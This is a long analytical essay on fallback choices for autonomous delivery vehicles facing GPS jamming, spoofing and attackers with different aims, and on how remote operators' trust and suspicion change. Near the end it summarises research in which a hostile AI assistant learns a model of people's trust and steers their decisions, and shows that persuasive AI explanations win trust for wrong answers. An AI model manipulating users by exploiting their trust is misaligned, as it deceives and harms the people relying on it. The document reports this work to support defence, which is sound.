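The delivery vehicle has the same problem. If its estimated position is correct to within 5 metres when jamming starts, navigation by wheel sensors begins with an error of at most 5 metres. If a spoofer has already shifted the estimated position by 300 metres, it begins with an error of 300 metres, and even perfect wheel sensors won't correct it. With jamming, the program can at least detect that the signal is missing and switch to another source.

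The US Army seems to have made the same judgment at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Humphreys, who has taken part in GPS tests there, says some of them involve spoofing, and the Army puts powerful jammers around the edge of the range to drown out the false signals before they mislead civilian aircraft. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) reports that he thinks an air ambulance probably flew into this jamming on 14 May 2026. The aircraft crashed into a mountain, killing all four people on board.

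The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, has not yet determined the cause, but its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) gives the sequence of events. Shortly after midnight, the crew told a controller that they had lost GPS and needed a heading. The controller guided them by radar, and they asked to use the airport's instrument landing system, which guides aircraft with radio beams from the ground. They then reported that they could see Ruidoso, their destination, and the controller cleared them to land by sight. The night was clear but moonless, and mountains lay between them and the airport. The aircraft hit the ground about seven minutes later.

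John Cox, a retired airline pilot, told the Associated Press that there had to be more to the crash than the loss of GPS (ABC News, *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, 2026). The flight briefing had warned of the jamming, and the crew had several fallbacks. But one of them, an instrument approach, had a weakness unrelated to satellites, because the landing charts prohibited it when a crew could not get the local air pressure setting. The airport's automated weather station was out of service. The NTSB has not said whether this affected the crew's choice.

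Other crews have coped well. In November 2026, a Finnair flight to Kuopio in Finland broke off its approach because of interference, climbed, changed runway and direction, and landed on time (Katola, 2026, *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*).

EASA's July bulletin recommends that airlines make sure their backups for satellite navigation work before flying into affected areas. Equipment that replaces a broken system should not rely on satellites, except on a single flight to a place where engineers can repair the system. EASA also wants national authorities to keep ground beacons available. For spoofing, it tells crews to compare satellite time with another clock. The FAA gives similar advice and recommends ground-based approaches after a suspected event, as Ryan reports in *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*.

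EASA's *GNSS Interference in Rotorcraft Operations* (2026) advises helicopter pilots to treat every integrity warning (an alert that navigation data may be unreliable) as real. This is sensible when the pilot can see the ground and easily switch to visual navigation. But if a delivery company followed the same rule and its vehicles shut down at every warning, anyone with a jammer could stop the fleet.

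### Checks for any fallback

**Is the fallback independent of the suspected part?** Engineers can disconnect the part in a trial and see what else stops working. EASA reports that a false satellite clock can cause aircraft to discard text messages from controllers. Similarly, if the delivery vehicle sets its clock from the suspected satellite receiver, it might reject a genuine stop command as out of date. The trial should also include ordinary breakdowns, such as an out-of-service weather station.

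An outsider may be able to stop an autonomous vehicle with a cardboard box. If each stop costs the company £50, a hundred boxes can cost it £5,000. The vehicle can respond to weak evidence with a less expensive fallback, such as slowing down, and require stronger evidence before it shuts down. It should not wait for confirmation when a pedestrian may be in the way.

An attacker may be able to keep a vehicle in its fallback mode with only occasional jamming. If the vehicle ignores its satellite navigation receiver for ten minutes after each alarm, six short bursts of jamming an hour could keep it off satellite navigation all day. A shorter wait would make this harder but might let the vehicle follow spoofed signals again sooner. The vehicle could instead return to satellite navigation when the satellite position agrees with landmarks its cameras recognise, provided the attacker does not control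 the map.

Most crews have nobody they can ask to stop the interference. In New Mexico, the controller could ask the military to stop jamming, but tracking data took more than six minutes after her first call to return to normal. In the UK government's *the growing risks to maritime safety*, a group of governments blames Russia for interference in the Baltic, and a ship's captain cannot switch off a transmitter there. The delivery company can control its own restart procedure. If the cloud service can end a fallback, so can an attacker who has compromised the service. A restart after a suspected attack should therefore need approval from someone who uses a separate link and has checked the vehicle's position independently.

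## How the attacker's aims and politics bear on the choice of fallback

Stopping a delivery vehicle defeats an attacker who wants it to crash but helps one who wants to rob it. The same alarm can therefore require opposite responses depending on the attacker's aim, which the company rarely knows when it has to choose.

### What different attackers want

*Understanding Adversaries*, by Adkins, Huska and Barnason, lists eight motives for attacking a computer system, from fun and fame to espionage and destruction. Six aims cover most of what might threaten a delivery vehicle.

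| Aim | What the attacker wants | Response that may help him |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | The vehicle stops where nobody is watching | Stopping at once |
| Extortion | The fleet stays out of service until the company pays | A shutdown the company cannot end by itself |
| Spying | The vehicle drives on with its cameras running | Treating the alarm as a fault and carrying on |
| Sabotage | The vehicle crashes or breaks down | Driving on with corrupted sensors |
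| Protest | The vehicle stops where people will see it | Stopping in a busy street |
| Coercion by a state | Many vehicles fail at a time the state chooses | A shutdown of the whole fleet |

An extortionist needs to control when a company's vehicles start again, because otherwise the company has no reason to pay. Ransomware works this way, usually by keeping a victim's data encrypted until the victim pays. A company that can rebuild its software from clean copies in an hour can stop its fleet without giving an extortionist much leverage, but one that would need a month would be under much more pressure to pay.

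A spy would prefer that no alarm went off. The vehicle films every street it drives along and records where it has been, and a foreign government may value that data more than the parcels. Adkins and colleagues describe how, in 2018, analysts found secret military bases in Syria on a public map from the fitness company Strava, because US troops there had tracked their workouts with its service. Against a spy, whether the vehicle keeps moving matters less than whether it keeps sending data over a link he can read.

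A defender may know who the attacker is without knowing what he wants. In 2018 the United States charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean, over a long series of attacks. According to Adkins and colleagues, these included ransomware meant to make money, a break-in at Sony Pictures meant to stop the release of a film, and intrusions at electric utilities, presumably for spying or destruction. A company that correctly traced an attack to the people behind this series would still have had to guess the attack's aim.

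### When the reaction is the goal

Unlike a thief, who gains only what he carries away, a political attacker gains from how other people react, so he may succeed even if the vehicle and its load are undamaged. He may want publicity for a cause, public fear of driverless vehicles, or a government ban on them. All of these are easier to get if many people see the vehicles fail.

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped at once in Wuhan, China. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. A few weeks later, the government suspended new permits across the country, so no company could add vehicles, start new tests or expand to another city. Baidu's shares fell 3.9 percent (Semafor, *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure*, 2026).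 Regulators resumed issuing permits only after finishing an industry-wide review in late June, and then gradually and only in some cities, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

Local police said the likely cause of the Baidu outage was a system fault, and nobody has shown that it was an attack. But an attacker who could cause such a halt might set back the whole industry for months without damaging any cars. A rival company would have less to gain than one might expect, because the suspension applied to Baidu's competitors too. Shares in two of them, Pony AI and WeRide, fell about 2 percent, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026).

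Adkins and colleagues note that activists who break into computers usually take credit in public. A political group could also falsely take credit for a fault, without attacking at all, and the claim would be hard to refute while the company was still looking for the cause. Four weeks after the Wuhan halt, Baidu had not commented on what caused it. A company that expects political attackers should therefore be able to show quickly, with evidence it can publish, that a fault was not an attack.

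The attacks on Waymo's driverless taxis in Los Angeles show that a motive can be hard to identify even when the attack is public. In June 2025, during protests against immigration raids, people smashed, spray-painted and set fire to several of the cars. *Why Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Became a Target of Protesters in Los Angeles* (de Guzman and Sutherland, 2025) gives several explanations. Some of the attackers may have wanted to block traffic. Others may have seen the cars as part of police surveillance, since the police had obtained footage from a Waymo car in an earlier investigation. Some activists argued that burning a car with no driver should attract less sympathy. Waymo told CBS News that it did not think anyone had targeted its cars intentionally, and that they had simply been there (*Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles*, 2025).

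404 Media's *Waymo pauses service in downtown LA neighborhood* (2025) reports that Waymo's fallback was to keep its cars out of downtown while still serving the rest of the city. This would have frustrated anyone who wanted a car to block a road with, but it gave people who objected to the cameras what they wanted. It was probably the right choice whichever aim the attackers had. Passengers had left the cars before the attacks and nobody from Waymo was hurt, according to Fortune (2025), but burning lithium-ion batteries release toxic gases that could have harmed people nearby. Waymo also gave up less by withdrawing from one district than it would have by leaving all of Los Angeles. But it has since paused service during other protests, which gives anyone who wants the cars off the streets some reason to think a protest will achieve that.

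A stop can also leave a person in danger. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes how two vandals attacked a Waymo in San Francisco one night in May while Sherman Watson was in the front passenger seat. The car would not move. For about ten minutes he could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to drive the car away, while the attackers shattered the windscreen. Waiting for obstacles to clear is sensible when a pedestrian will soon walk on, but these attackers did not intend to leave.

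A company should still stop an unsafe vehicle, even if the stop gives an attacker publicity. A crash would attract more attention than a stop. The company can often make a safe stop less conspicuous, for example by having vehicles pull into side streets instead of halting in traffic, and by stopping only the vehicles that depend on the suspect component.

### Public trust after a hack

*Trust and blame in autonomous vehicles*, by Marcinkiewicz, Zhang and colleagues, describes three online experiments on how a hack affects public confidence. In the first, 163 people in the UK read a review of an imaginary self-driving car and watched an animation filmed from inside it. The car encountered a bus ahead five times and overtook when it was safe. The fifth time, the dashboard malfunctioned and a warning beeped. Participants learned that this was a cyber attack, then read either four favourable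 or four unfavourable statements about the company's response.

Average trust in the car fell from about 80 to 34 on a scale of 0 to 100, and trust in the company fell from 70 to 33. But willingness to use any self-driving car fell only from 50 to 43, and trust in self-driving cars in general rose from 37 to 41. Participants had just watched four uneventful encounters with a bus, which may have reassured them about the technology.

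On this evidence, a hack is likely to be more useful to an attacker who wants to ruin one company than to one who wants to turn the public against all driverless vehicles. Governments, however, may treat the whole industry alike, as happened with Baidu and its competitors.

Trust in the company averaged about 48 among people who read that it had responded well to the attack and 18 among those who read that it had responded badly. Its earlier security rating, which ranged from 0.8 to 4.8 stars, had no clear effect on trust after the attack. The other two experiments, with 155 people each in the UK and Japan, gave participants a fuller explanation of the security rating. Trust in the car fell from 76 to 32 in the UK and from 66 to 36 in Japan, and a good response again helped in both countries. This time a low security rating reduced trust more in the UK, leaving people there less trusting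 after the attack than people in Japan.

UNSW's press article about this line of research, *One cyberattack could kill trust in autonomous vehicles*, makes the much stronger claim that most people tested would never get into a self-driving car again after a hack. The first experiment does not support this. If more than half of the participants had put their willingness at zero, the others would have had to average nearly 90 to produce a mean of 43, and the answers would have varied much more than they did.

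The most important question for choosing a fallback is whether an attack reduces trust more than a fault with the same symptoms. The experiments also cannot answer this, because every participant learned that the malfunction was an attack. Marcinkiewicz and colleagues did not compare a car that stopped with one that drove on, either. And people who watch an animation at home may react differently from people stuck on an overpass.

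### Putting losses on each aim

A company can work out how much the attacker's aim matters by estimating the loss from each fallback under each possible cause of an alarm. The losses below are made up and in arbitrary units. In a crash attack, the attacker wants the vehicle to hit something. In a halt attack, he wants it to stop, as a protester or an extortionist might.

| Fallback | Fault | Crash attack | Halt attack | Theft |
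|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 10 | 10 | 60 | 80 |
| Continue on own sensors | 15 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| Hand over to remote operator | 5 | 50 | 20 | 70 |

Stopping does little harm if the attacker wants to cause a crash, but a lot if the attacker is a thief. Continuing is risky in a crash attack because the attacker may also have corrupted the vehicle's own sensors. The operator handles faults better than attacks, because a thief can use the time she takes to understand what is happening, and a crash attacker may control what she sees.

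Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the alarm is due to an attack, and the three kinds of attack are equally likely. The expected loss from handing over to the operator is 0.9 × 5 for a fault plus (0.1/3) × (50 + 20 + 70) for an attack, or about 9.2. The same calculation gives the other figures:

| Fallback | 10% chance of attack, aims equally likely | 50% chance of attack, aims equally likely | 50% chance of attack, 80% of attacks aim for a crash |
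|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 14.0 | 30.0 | 16.0 |
| Continue on own sensors | 16.0 | 20.0 | 25.3 |
| Hand over to remote operator | 9.2 | 25.8 | 27.0 |

Relying on the operator is the best choice in the first case, continuing is best in the second, and stopping is best in the third. If the aims are equally likely, continuing becomes a better choice than relying on the operator once the chance of an attack exceeds about 32 percent.

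At a 10 percent chance of attack, handing over has the lowest expected loss whatever the attacker's aim. At 50 percent, the best choice can depend on the aim. If the other two aims are equally likely, stopping becomes better than continuing once the company is more than about 58 percent sure that an attacker would want a crash. If the company could always learn which kind of attack it might be facing, but not whether the alarm was a fault, its expected loss would fall from 20 to about 13.

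If the company has no useful estimate of these chances, it can compare worst losses, as in robust optimisation. The worst loss is 80 for stopping, 70 for the operator and 40 for continuing, so it should continue. It could instead compare regrets, where a fallback's regret is its loss minus the loss from the best fallback for the same cause. If the cause is theft, stopping loses 80 and the best fallback, continuing, loses 20, so the regret for stopping is 60. The largest regret is 60 for stopping, 50 for the operator and 30 for continuing, so the company should again continue.

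If 90 percent of alarms are faults and the attacker's possible aims are equally likely, a company that always continues as a precaution loses almost 7 more per alarm than one that hands over to the operator.

The result also depends on how the company values a crash. If the two crash losses, 40 and 50, each rose by more than 60, stopping would have the lowest expected loss in the second case too. Since a crash may kill someone, the company should probably test much higher figures. The table also omits spying, where continuing might be the most harmful response.

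### An attacker who knows the rule

The calculations so far leave out the fallback's effect on the attacker's aim. A vehicle known to always stop attracts thieves, while attackers who want a crash are drawn to one known to always continue.

A rule that depends on the attacker's apparent aim can be even worse. Suppose the vehicle stops when an attack seems meant to cause a crash and continues otherwise. A thief can then make his attack look like an attempt to cause a crash, so the vehicle stops and the company loses 80 instead of 20. He only needs to know which signs the vehicle checks for, and he may be able to learn them by triggering alarms on low-value deliveries and watching what the vehicle does.

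Game theorists often recommend making the choice partly at random, so that the attacker cannot plan around it. With the losses above, a vehicle that stops in two out of nine cases and continues in the rest has an expected loss of about 33 against either a crash attack or a theft, and 25 against a halt attack. No attacker can then expect to cause the company a loss greater than about 33, whereas he could expect to cause a loss of 40 if the vehicle always continued.

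This is a modest improvement, and it assumes that the attacker will choose whichever attack does the most damage. If only thieves are interested in the vehicle, stopping at random raises the company's expected loss from 20 to 33. An attacker can also keep trying. The chance that the vehicle stops for a thief at least once in five alarms is 72 percent. The company would also find it awkward to explain to an injured pedestrian's family that the vehicle drove on because of a random draw.

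Improving the fallback may work better than hiding it. The vehicle could drive to a busy loading bay nearby and stop there, out of traffic and in view of other people. Suppose this cuts the loss in a theft from 80 to 30 and in a halt attack from 60 to 40, but raises the loss in a crash attack from 10 to 15 because of the extra driving. At a 50 percent chance of attack with equally likely aims, the expected loss from stopping falls from 30 to 19.2, slightly below the loss from continuing. Even an attacker who knows about the loading bay may be unable to make much use of it.

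### Should the company guess the aim at all?

One reason to consider the attacker's aim is that it can change the best choice from continuing to stopping. A company that ignores the aim still makes an assumption about it. Treating every aim as equally likely, for example, is a guess about intent, and probably a bad one if the vehicle is full of prescription drugs. Adversarial risk analysis also requires some estimate of what the attacker wants.

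The case against it is that the evidence is usually poor and the attacker can supply some of it. Suppose the chance of an attack is 50 percent and some sign, such as false sensor readings near a crossing, appears in 80 percent of crash attacks and 20 percent of other attacks. If the aims were equally likely at first, and the sign does not change the chance of an attack, seeing it raises the chance that an attacker wants a crash from 33 to 67 percent, which is enough to justify stopping. But if thieves and protesters learn to produce the sign in half of their attacks, seeing it raises the chance only to 44 percent, and the company should continue. A company that didn't notice the change and stopped would lose about 27 on average instead of 21.

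For years, hackers have tried false flag operations, in which they leave evidence that points to someone else. The Intercept's *Masquerading hackers are forcing a rethink of how attacks are traced* (2017) describes research by Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade and Costin Raiu of the security company Kaspersky. Investigators often attribute an attack by matching its code and servers to those in earlier attacks, but one intelligence agency can steal another's tools and use them.

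One group, TigerMilk, attacked the Peruvian military using a digital certificate from Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. The certificate had once made malicious files look like legitimate software, but its issuer had revoked it before TigerMilk used it, so it was of little use for breaking in. The Kaspersky researchers concluded that TigerMilk included it only to make investigators blame the makers of Stuxnet.

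Attackers can fake a motive as well as an identity. The Cipher Brief quotes an account in which Russia invented a "Cyber Caliphate" that declared jihad online and attacked a French broadcaster. Others hide their motive by attacking unrelated victims, as the hackers behind the Wild Neutron campaign did, according to ITPro's *False flags making it harder to find root of cybercrime*.

Guerrero-Saade nevertheless thinks that convincing false flags are rare and that most attribution is accurate. An impostor has to copy everything about another group, including how its members behave once inside a victim's computer, and one mistake can give him away. In one case, researchers followed what seemed to be a new Russian-speaking group for six to eight months. They had almost decided that it was new when it used an old tool belonging to Turla, a group they already knew.

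This is reassuring about investigations that last months, but a delivery vehicle has to choose a fallback within seconds. It also checks far fewer signs than investigators would, so a thief has much less to imitate. Evidence about the attacker's aim is therefore more useful for setting the vehicle's rules in advance than for interpreting a particular alarm.

The best evidence for this purpose comes from circumstances the attacker does not control. A company can usually rely on its own records of what is in the vehicle, where thieves have struck before, and whether a protest is planned along the route. Even these are not entirely reliable, since a saboteur who wanted his attack to look like a robbery could order something expensive so that the vehicle would be carrying it.

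### Accident, crime or espionage

Internet routing has a similar problem with a longer record. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and traffic follows these announcements. If a network announces a false route, other people's traffic may pass through that network or be lost. Moriano, Achar and Camp (2017), in *Incompetents, criminals, or spies*, report that tens of thousands of routing anomalies occur each year, not counting simple leaks, and that any of them could be an accident, a crime or an intelligence operation.

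A few cases are clear. In 2012 a small Australian provider mistakenly passed the routes of one large network to another. Much of the country's traffic then overloaded the small provider, and Australia lost its internet connection for hours. In another case, someone used false routes to steal as much as $9,000 a day from people creating bitcoins. He diverted their traffic for only minutes at a time, and did so 22 times over four months before anyone detected him.

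Other cases have mixed or unknown causes. In 2008 Pakistan tried to block YouTube within its borders, and the false route it used spread and cut off users in Europe and northern Africa. The block was political, but its spread seems to have been a mistake. In 2011 some Facebook traffic passed through China, when Facebook did not encrypt updates and more than 100,000 US troops were serving in Iraq and Afghanistan. The detour would have been very useful to Chinese intelligence, but it may have been an accident. So many networks make mistakes that a motive is weak evidence of an attack.

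Moriano and colleagues looked for patterns across countries instead of explaining each case. They reasoned that if incompetence caused most anomalies, countries with little technical expertise should produce more than their share. They compared four years of anomalies with economic and political data. Technology exports, one of their measures of expertise, had no significant effect, which counts against incompetence as the main cause. Some of the results fitted theories of crime. Anomalies were also associated with civil conflict and surveillance, as they might be if intelligence agencies were responsible.

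These are correlations between countries, and exports are an indirect measure of whether a network engineer will mistype a route. Even if the pattern is real, it can't show why a particular route changed on a particular day, though it can help a network operator estimate how common each cause is. Moriano and colleagues point out that this matters for choosing defences, because a complicated security system might stop some criminals but lead engineers who find it hard to use to make more mistakes.

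The delivery company can use its own records in the same way. If thieves cause most of the deliberate interference in one district and protesters cause most of it in another, the company can give the vehicle different rules in each. The network operator has the advantage that restoring the correct route is useful whatever the cause, so it can act first and investigate the motive later. The company should look for fallbacks that are useful whatever the motive before it relies on a guess about intent.

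### Five missiles

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov made the best-known successful inference about an attacker's intentions on 26 September 1983. He was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and they would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

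He reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a country starting a nuclear war would launch hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to strike back with almost everything it had. He also did not fully trust the warning system, which was new, and ground radar had not picked up any missiles. An investigation later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

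Petrov's argument depends on how likely the evidence is under each explanation. Suppose that one real first strike in 1,000 would begin with as few as five missiles, but half of all malfunctions would show so few. Seeing only five would then favour a malfunction by a factor of 500. Even if he had thought beforehand that a real attack was ten times as likely as a malfunction, he should have concluded that the odds were about 50 to 1 against an attack.

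The factor of 500 depends on what Petrov thought the United States would want. An attacker with a different aim might well have launched five missiles, perhaps to destroy the Soviet leadership before it could order a response, or to make a limited strike as a threat. A rogue officer might have had only five to launch. Petrov had good evidence against a planned, all-out attack but much weaker evidence against these other kinds of attack.

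The reasoning also fails if the attacker can make an attack look like a malfunction without making it much less effective. The United States could not easily have done so, because a first strike of five missiles would have given up most of the advantage of striking first. The small number of missiles was therefore far more informative than a clue that an attacker could change freely.

If six of the delivery company's vehicles raise alarms at once, the cause may still be a thief who wants to rob only one of them. Jamming all six may take no more effort than jamming one, and it keeps the remote operator busy. The case for a fault would be stronger if the vehicles were in six different cities, because the thief would then need six transmitters and several accomplices.

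For Petrov, wrongly reporting an attack was also more dangerous than wrongly dismissing one. A false report might have started a nuclear war. If he had dismissed a real attack, ground radar would have detected the missiles some minutes later, although his superiors would have lost time they badly needed. When a vehicle's cameras and satellite receiver disagree near a crossing, wrongly dismissing the alarm is usually the more dangerous mistake. It could kill a pedestrian, while slowing down until another sensor resolves the disagreement delays the vehicle by a few seconds.

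## Matching human operators' trust to the threat

Petrov doubted the satellite warning partly because the system was new. The remote operator who watches the delivery vehicles has reason to trust hers, because she has seen thousands of trips go well. Those trips are good evidence about faults but poor evidence about a thief who is waiting for one particular cargo. To match her trust to the threat, a company has to know how that trust is likely to change if nobody intervenes.

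### How trust rises and falls

Trust usually grows with uneventful experience. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) measured trust repeatedly during simulated automated drives and found that it increased. Failures affect trust about 1.5 times as much as successes, according to a meta-analysis (a study pooling the results of many others) cited in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026). That figure is rough, and Kalluri gives two different counts of the studies behind it.

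Even with this ratio, an operator can come to trust a bad system. If each success adds 1 point of trust and each failure removes 1.5, trust rises as long as more than 60 percent of trips succeed, so a vehicle that failed on a third of its trips would slowly gain her trust. Similarly, in Kalluri's computer simulation of human-robot teams, an unreliable robot earned the highest trust of any scenario while the team completed only 33 percent of its tasks. The simulation had no human participants, so it shows only that such a mismatch could happen.

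An operator may also judge a mistake by its consequences. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) gives the example of a medical program that misdiagnoses two patients. One has a colonoscopy anyway, and removing his polyps saves his life. The other cannot afford one and develops cancer. People may well trust the program less after the second case, even though it was equally wrong both times. Similarly, an operator might forget a spoofing attempt that failed only because the vehicle was stuck in traffic.

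People also differ in how they trust automation. In *Trust Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Interaction*, Chung and Yang (2024) had 130 people search drone photographs of 100 sites for threats while using a joystick to keep a drifting circle in place. An automatic detector helped them but was right at only 62 to 70 percent of sites. Participants fell into three groups. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust in line with the evidence, "oscillators" swung widely, and "disbelievers" trusted the detector very little. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of such systems, and they were the least likely to follow the detector blindly. A model based on seven personal traits put 70 percent of people in the right group, so using it to choose operators would misclassify about three in ten.

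The detectors in this experiment also show why trust should depend on the threat. All of them caught about 80 percent of threats and raised false alarms at about 40 percent of safe sites. They differed in overall reliability only because some participants faced more threats than others:

| Threats in 100 sites | Overall reliability | Alerts that were correct | All-clears that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
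| 10 | 62% | 8 of 44 (18%) | 54 of 56 (96%) |
| 50 | 70% | 40 of 60 (67%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

As threats become more common, an operator should trust the same detector more when it raises an alert and less when it doesn't. Telling her that it is "70 percent reliable" would not help her make either adjustment.

### Suspicion

The US National Academies' review *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points out that most research on trust in teams and automation assumes a shared goal. An operator who faces an attacker also needs to consider that someone may want her to fail.

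Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014), in *The construct of suspicion*, define suspicion as a combination of uncertainty, extra thinking (such as looking for other explanations of something odd), and a sense that someone may intend harm. Suspicion differs from low trust, since an operator who knows that the cameras work badly in fog trusts them less without suspecting anyone. If a vehicle turns towards the empty yard on a clear day and she wonders whether a map error or a thief is responsible, she is suspicious. Proof of a theft would end her suspicion in this sense, because she would no longer be uncertain.

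Bobko and colleagues concluded from earlier research that trust inhibits suspicion, while distrust can trigger it. An operator who has come to trust the fleet is therefore less likely to look for another explanation when a vehicle behaves oddly, and a thief can benefit by waiting for that trust to develop.

### The sentinel experiment

Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, studied how suspicion affects operators' decisions. Thirty-two air force officers supervised an unmanned ground vehicle in eight simulated mission scenarios. An automatic detector, called a sentinel, watched for cyber attacks, but it sometimes missed an attack or raised a false alert. The researchers compared the officers' suspicion with the quality and speed of their decisions.

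The officers became more suspicious when an attack and an alert came together, but not when there was only an alert. They also became more suspicious when the sentinel missed an attack. They looked for more information, took longer to respond, and differed widely in what they did. In these scenarios, 17.2 percent of responses were less desirable and 21.9 percent showed over-reliance on the system. When the sentinel raised a false alert, 95.3 percent of responses were highly desirable.

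These percentages match 11, 14 and 61 responses out of 64, the number 32 officers would give in two scenarios of each kind. If the less desirable and over-reliant responses do not overlap, 25 of 64 responses were flawed after a missed attack, compared with 3 of 64 after a false alert. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact rates are uncertain. Even if all 64 responses were independent, the true rate of over-reliance could easily be from about 13 to 33 percent. The range is probably wider because two responses from the same officer are not independent.

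Overall, more suspicion went with worse performance. This does not show that suspicion caused the poor decisions, because a confusing scenario could make people both suspicious and slow. The link with speed is also unclear. Gay's 2017 dissertation, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which taken literally means that more suspicious operators responded faster. Gay also found that an alert can prompt a wider search for information, and that this search may lead to suspicion.

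The good results with false alerts may not carry over to a delivery company. If half the scenarios contained an attack, as seems likely from the counts, the officers had good reason to investigate every alert. An operator who has dismissed 40 false alerts this month has less reason to investigate the next one. The finding about missed attacks seems more likely to carry over, because the operator will probably be even less prepared for an attack than officers who knew they were in an experiment.

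### Reactions to errors and to bad intent

An operator may react differently to a vehicle that failed than to one that seems to have betrayed her. Clark's Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Integrity-Based Trust Violations Within Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), compared the two reactions. As Clark explains in a talk, *The Effect of Perceived Benevolence on Trust in Automation*, 106 participants earned points by searching images with an AI teammate called BRIAN, then chose how many points to invest in it. BRIAN lost all the invested points through an error in one version of the experiment and stole them in the other.

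Participants reported significantly less trust after the theft, although both versions cost them everything they had invested. The difference between the versions' effects was larger for people who had invested more. The amounts people invested matched their reported trust better than their reliance on BRIAN did, so a company that measures trust only by how often operators accept advice may miss a change in trust.

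Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, ran a similar comparison without a thief. In a video game, 44 students followed a partner through an area with hidden explosives. The partner was either a virtual soldier or a virtual four-legged robot. After it had steered them round one explosive, another went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. The partner then explained either that its sensor had been too weak or that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Each student did one mission with each explanation, and rated the partner's ability, benevolence (concern for the student's interests) and integrity out of 5:

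| Explanation | Quality rated | Before explosion | After explosion | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Admitting an error almost fully restored the ratings for benevolence and integrity, while explaining a deliberate choice lowered the benevolence rating further. The pattern was the same for the soldier and the robot. But the explanation had no significant effect on whether students would take the partner on another mission, which is closer to a measure of trust as willingness to act. The partner also meant no harm, so the experiment does not show how people react to sabotage.

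However, Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues compared failures of ability, benevolence and integrity in a trust game and found that failures of ability had the largest effect. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2021) also reports that failures of ability had much stronger effects than the other two. Capiola works at AFRL, so the two findings may not be independent. Still, a company should not assume that its operators will react more strongly to an attack than to a breakdown.

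The choice of who gives the explanation also needs care. A thief who controls the vehicle's messages can explain a strange detour by reporting a weak sensor. In the experiment by Kox and colleagues, a similar explanation restored the partner's reputation for good intentions, although the partner offered no evidence for it.

### Attacks on the operator's trust

A thief can deliberately raise or lower the operator's trust. He can make a compromised cloud service look reliable by letting it work well for months, or make a working satellite receiver look broken by jamming it briefly every day until the operator ignores its alerts.

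In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025) had teams of three people answer trivia questions with help from an AI assistant they didn't know was hostile. The assistant learned a model of how the players' trust changed and used it to steer the group's decisions. The researchers tried two such models, and both harmed the team. Using limited information about earlier rounds, one of the models could accurately predict how people would rate their teammates.

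The timing of an attack matters because people stop relying on a system that has visibly failed. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, analysed this with a mathematical model and a simulation. Suppose an operator makes ten decisions with a route planner, following it until it makes an obvious mistake. The planner is wrong 20 percent of the time when it is not under attack and always wrong when it is. The operator is wrong 10 percent of the time on her own.

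If the attacker strikes at the first of ten decisions, the operator makes the other nine herself, and the expected number of errors is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. If he waits until the last decision, she follows the planner for the first nine, and the expected number is 9 × 0.2 + 1, or 2.8. A second attack immediately after the first has no effect, because she is no longer following the planner. But if she trusts the planner again after three decisions, attacks on the first and last decisions cause an expected 1 + 3 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.2 + 1 errors, or 3.3. More frequent attacks were not always more effective in the simulation either.

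In this example, waiting helps the attacker only because the planner is worse than the operator even when nobody attacks it. If the planner were normally wrong just 2 percent of the time, a late attack would lead to about 1.2 errors, while an early attack would still lead to 1.9. The attacker would then do more harm by attacking early and scaring her away from a good system. No people took part in this study, and real operators may not abandon a planner after one mistake. There is also little research on the subject. Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on attacks against AI and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors, although their automatic filter may have missed some.

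The same three researchers, Fan, Zhang and Yuan, later tested people in *When AI Persuades* (2026). They showed 205 participants 40 questions each, with an AI's answer and explanation for each question. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

In about 65 percent of cases, participants based their trust rating on the explanation. Those ratings averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. When participants relied on their own knowledge, the ratings averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. On easy questions, participants trusted right answers much more than wrong ones, but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. The most persuasive explanations tended to use a neutral tone and include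 citations or statistics, much as an expert would.

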